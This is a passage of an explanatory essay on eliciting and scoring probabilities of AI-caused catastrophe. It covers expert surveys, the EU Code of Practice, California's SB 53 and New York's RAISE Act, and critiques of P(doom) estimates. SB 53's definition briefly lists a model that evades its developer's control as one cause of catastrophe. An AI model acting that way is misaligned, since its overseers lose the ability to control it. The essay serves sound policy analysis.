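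One question asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. This is a threshold probability, but it combines two different thresholds. A single plane crash could kill 50 people, while $100 billion is a hundred times the damage threshold in California law. The answer doesn't show how much of the 62% comes from each.

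For other questions, forecasters gave quantiles of a date. Assuming that such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models had already been released. A forecaster who correctly expected the government to intervene could therefore still lose points because of the question's wording.

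The panel also made conditional forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. The table gives the median expert's answers. Catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
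| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute summarizes the first three rows as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% under rapid progress, so AI accounts for about two thirds of the total.

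The cybercrime forecasts come closest to the form above. The FBI publishes a total every year (nearly $21 billion for 2025), so anyone can check the forecasts against it. The experts also gave an upper quantile, a one-in-four chance that the total reaches at least $93 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid. But at most one of the two scenarios will come true, so at least half of the table will never be scored. None of the published figures gives an average severity, such as the expected number of deaths in a catastrophe that passed the 10% mark.

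Making a question scoreable can change what it measures, as an earlier LEAP question shows. Forecasters had to predict what share of the panel would later vote for each progress scenario as the closest to reality. The institute first reported the answers as though they were probabilities of the scenarios. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone certain that 40% of the panel would vote for "rapid" and 60% for "slow" should answer 40% for "rapid", even though she is sure it will lose. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings held.

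MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* went further towards full distributions by asking 272 experts to spread probability over five levels of severity for each of 24 risks. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody adds new safeguards. By contrast, LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Much of the gap could come from definitions, since the MIT study counted any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Five probabilities can be given a proper score, but someone must first decide which level occurred, and people would disagree about whether democratic norms had collapsed.

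AI systems now answer questions like these every week. On the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) dashboard, several leading models forecast catastrophes at different severity thresholds and dates, with separate forecasts for faster and slower progress. Each model does its own research and gives a short rationale with its main sources. The format resembles the first three rows of the sample report.

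### What the law asks for

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable form, with or without numbers. The code's examples range from a label such as "moderate" to a matrix that pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

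A regulator could score the distribution as it stands, but not the label "moderate", because no outcome would show that the label was wrong. For the matrix, a score can reward the right choice of band if the regulator fixes the bands in advance. If the company chooses its own range of probabilities, it can make the range so wide that it is never wrong.

Suppose the bands are below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 1%, and above 1%. For each boundary, a company that chose a band above it pays the boundary probability if the harm doesn't happen, and a company that chose a band below it pays 1 minus that probability if the harm happens. A company that believes the probability of harm is 0.5% expects to pay 0.0059 for the middle band, 0.0099 for the lowest and 0.0109 for the highest, so it expects to pay least by choosing the band that matches its belief. The Code's own example would therefore need only a small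 change.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the duty to estimate risk a major advance, because companies typically just compare test results with capability thresholds. The Code still relies on capabilities for decisions, since companies must define their risk tiers by what a model can do and may add risk estimates. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies compare their estimates with acceptance criteria set beforehand. They may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, so they have an incentive to understate it. Lovén and colleagues analyzed this incentive.

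Two other parts of the Code would suit scoring better. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A regulator could check these forecasts within a few years, although the company influences the date and runs many of the tests that determine it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories have discussed combining their estimates into one industry forecast. A regulator would also need to keep each company's own forecast to score that company. The Code also requires a safety margin that takes account of, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which nobody can measure if the past assessments were labels.

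The American laws require less. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first such law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

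That is nearly a threshold question, but the law doesn't require developers to report the probability. Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results in whatever form they like. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries about the internal use of their models, by default every three months. Instead of using a score, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban may deter a developer from hiding a test result, but it would do little to stop one that believes a probability is 0.5% from writing "very low".

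New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which rewrote it, defines catastrophic risk as California's law does, also asks for summaries, and bans false statements in nearly the same words. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The incident reports are the most useful part of both laws for scoring, because they record outcomes. If either state also asked each developer to estimate the probability of a reportable incident over the next year, its officials could score the answers. Outsiders couldn't score them, because the annual public reports will contain only anonymized totals.

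### Whether policy should rest on these numbers

An honest probability can still be a bad basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and they see only a few ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of similar cases, but human extinction from AI has none. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

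A forecaster's track record may not make up for this. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine a forecaster F who always reports the true probability and a forecaster G who does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F needs about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

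Those numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck in who gets the easier questions hides the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, a rough calculation gives about 110,000 questions for the log score and 80,000 for the Brier score. The forecasts differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%, which are about one in 100, so a test made up entirely of such questions would need about a thousand. Detecting gross exaggeration takes even fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

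So their claim that such exaggeration is undetectable is too strong. Their point about similar cases is harder to answer, because the 300 events wouldn't be extinctions, and a forecaster could be accurate about all of them and still be wrong about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because it penalizes a report of zero so heavily. More precisely, they note in a footnote, the best report is the mean. A forecaster who considers 1% and 0.01% equally likely to be right should report about 0.5%. That is about 50 times the lower figure, but it is the right number for calculating an expected loss.

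They would rather have forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, and policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader points out in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking for the probability of a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence for it, and the strength of the evidence against it. In its example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so your "Belief" is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

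An expert who gives a 25% probability of extinction might have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence at all. A policymaker would want to know which, but a score based on one outcome can't distinguish these cases, just as it couldn't distinguish the firm system from the undecided one earlier. Lohn concedes that Belief and Plausibility are no easier to elicit accurately than probabilities. Combining experts' answers also depends on how the rest of their certainty is treated. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 0.32 if the rest counts as ignorance, and 0.03 or 0.04 if it counts as evidence against. Belief and Plausibility are still worth asking for as an explanation of the scored probability.

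*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises an earlier difficulty, that nobody can list every catastrophe AI might cause. A loss threshold avoids part of this problem, since "at least $10 billion" covers every cause, including those nobody has thought of. But a forecaster that hasn't thought of a cause will probably give too low a probability, even though it is reporting honestly. The paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. The proposal is modeled on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Such work could improve the beliefs that a score then extracts.

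The main reply to all these critics is that people can compare scored probabilities and correct them. Suppose developers report a 2% chance of a loss of at least $1 billion for each of 50 independent deployments in a year. If the reports are right, about one such loss should happen. The chance of five or more would be only 0.3%, so if that happened the regulator could tell the developers to raise their estimates, and could see whose estimates had been lowest. If all 50 reports had said "moderate", the regulator would have no figure to correct. A $100 billion loss would happen only about once in 20 years at the reported 0.1% chance per deployment, so the regulator would have to judge that figure mostly by each developer's record of predicting smaller losses.
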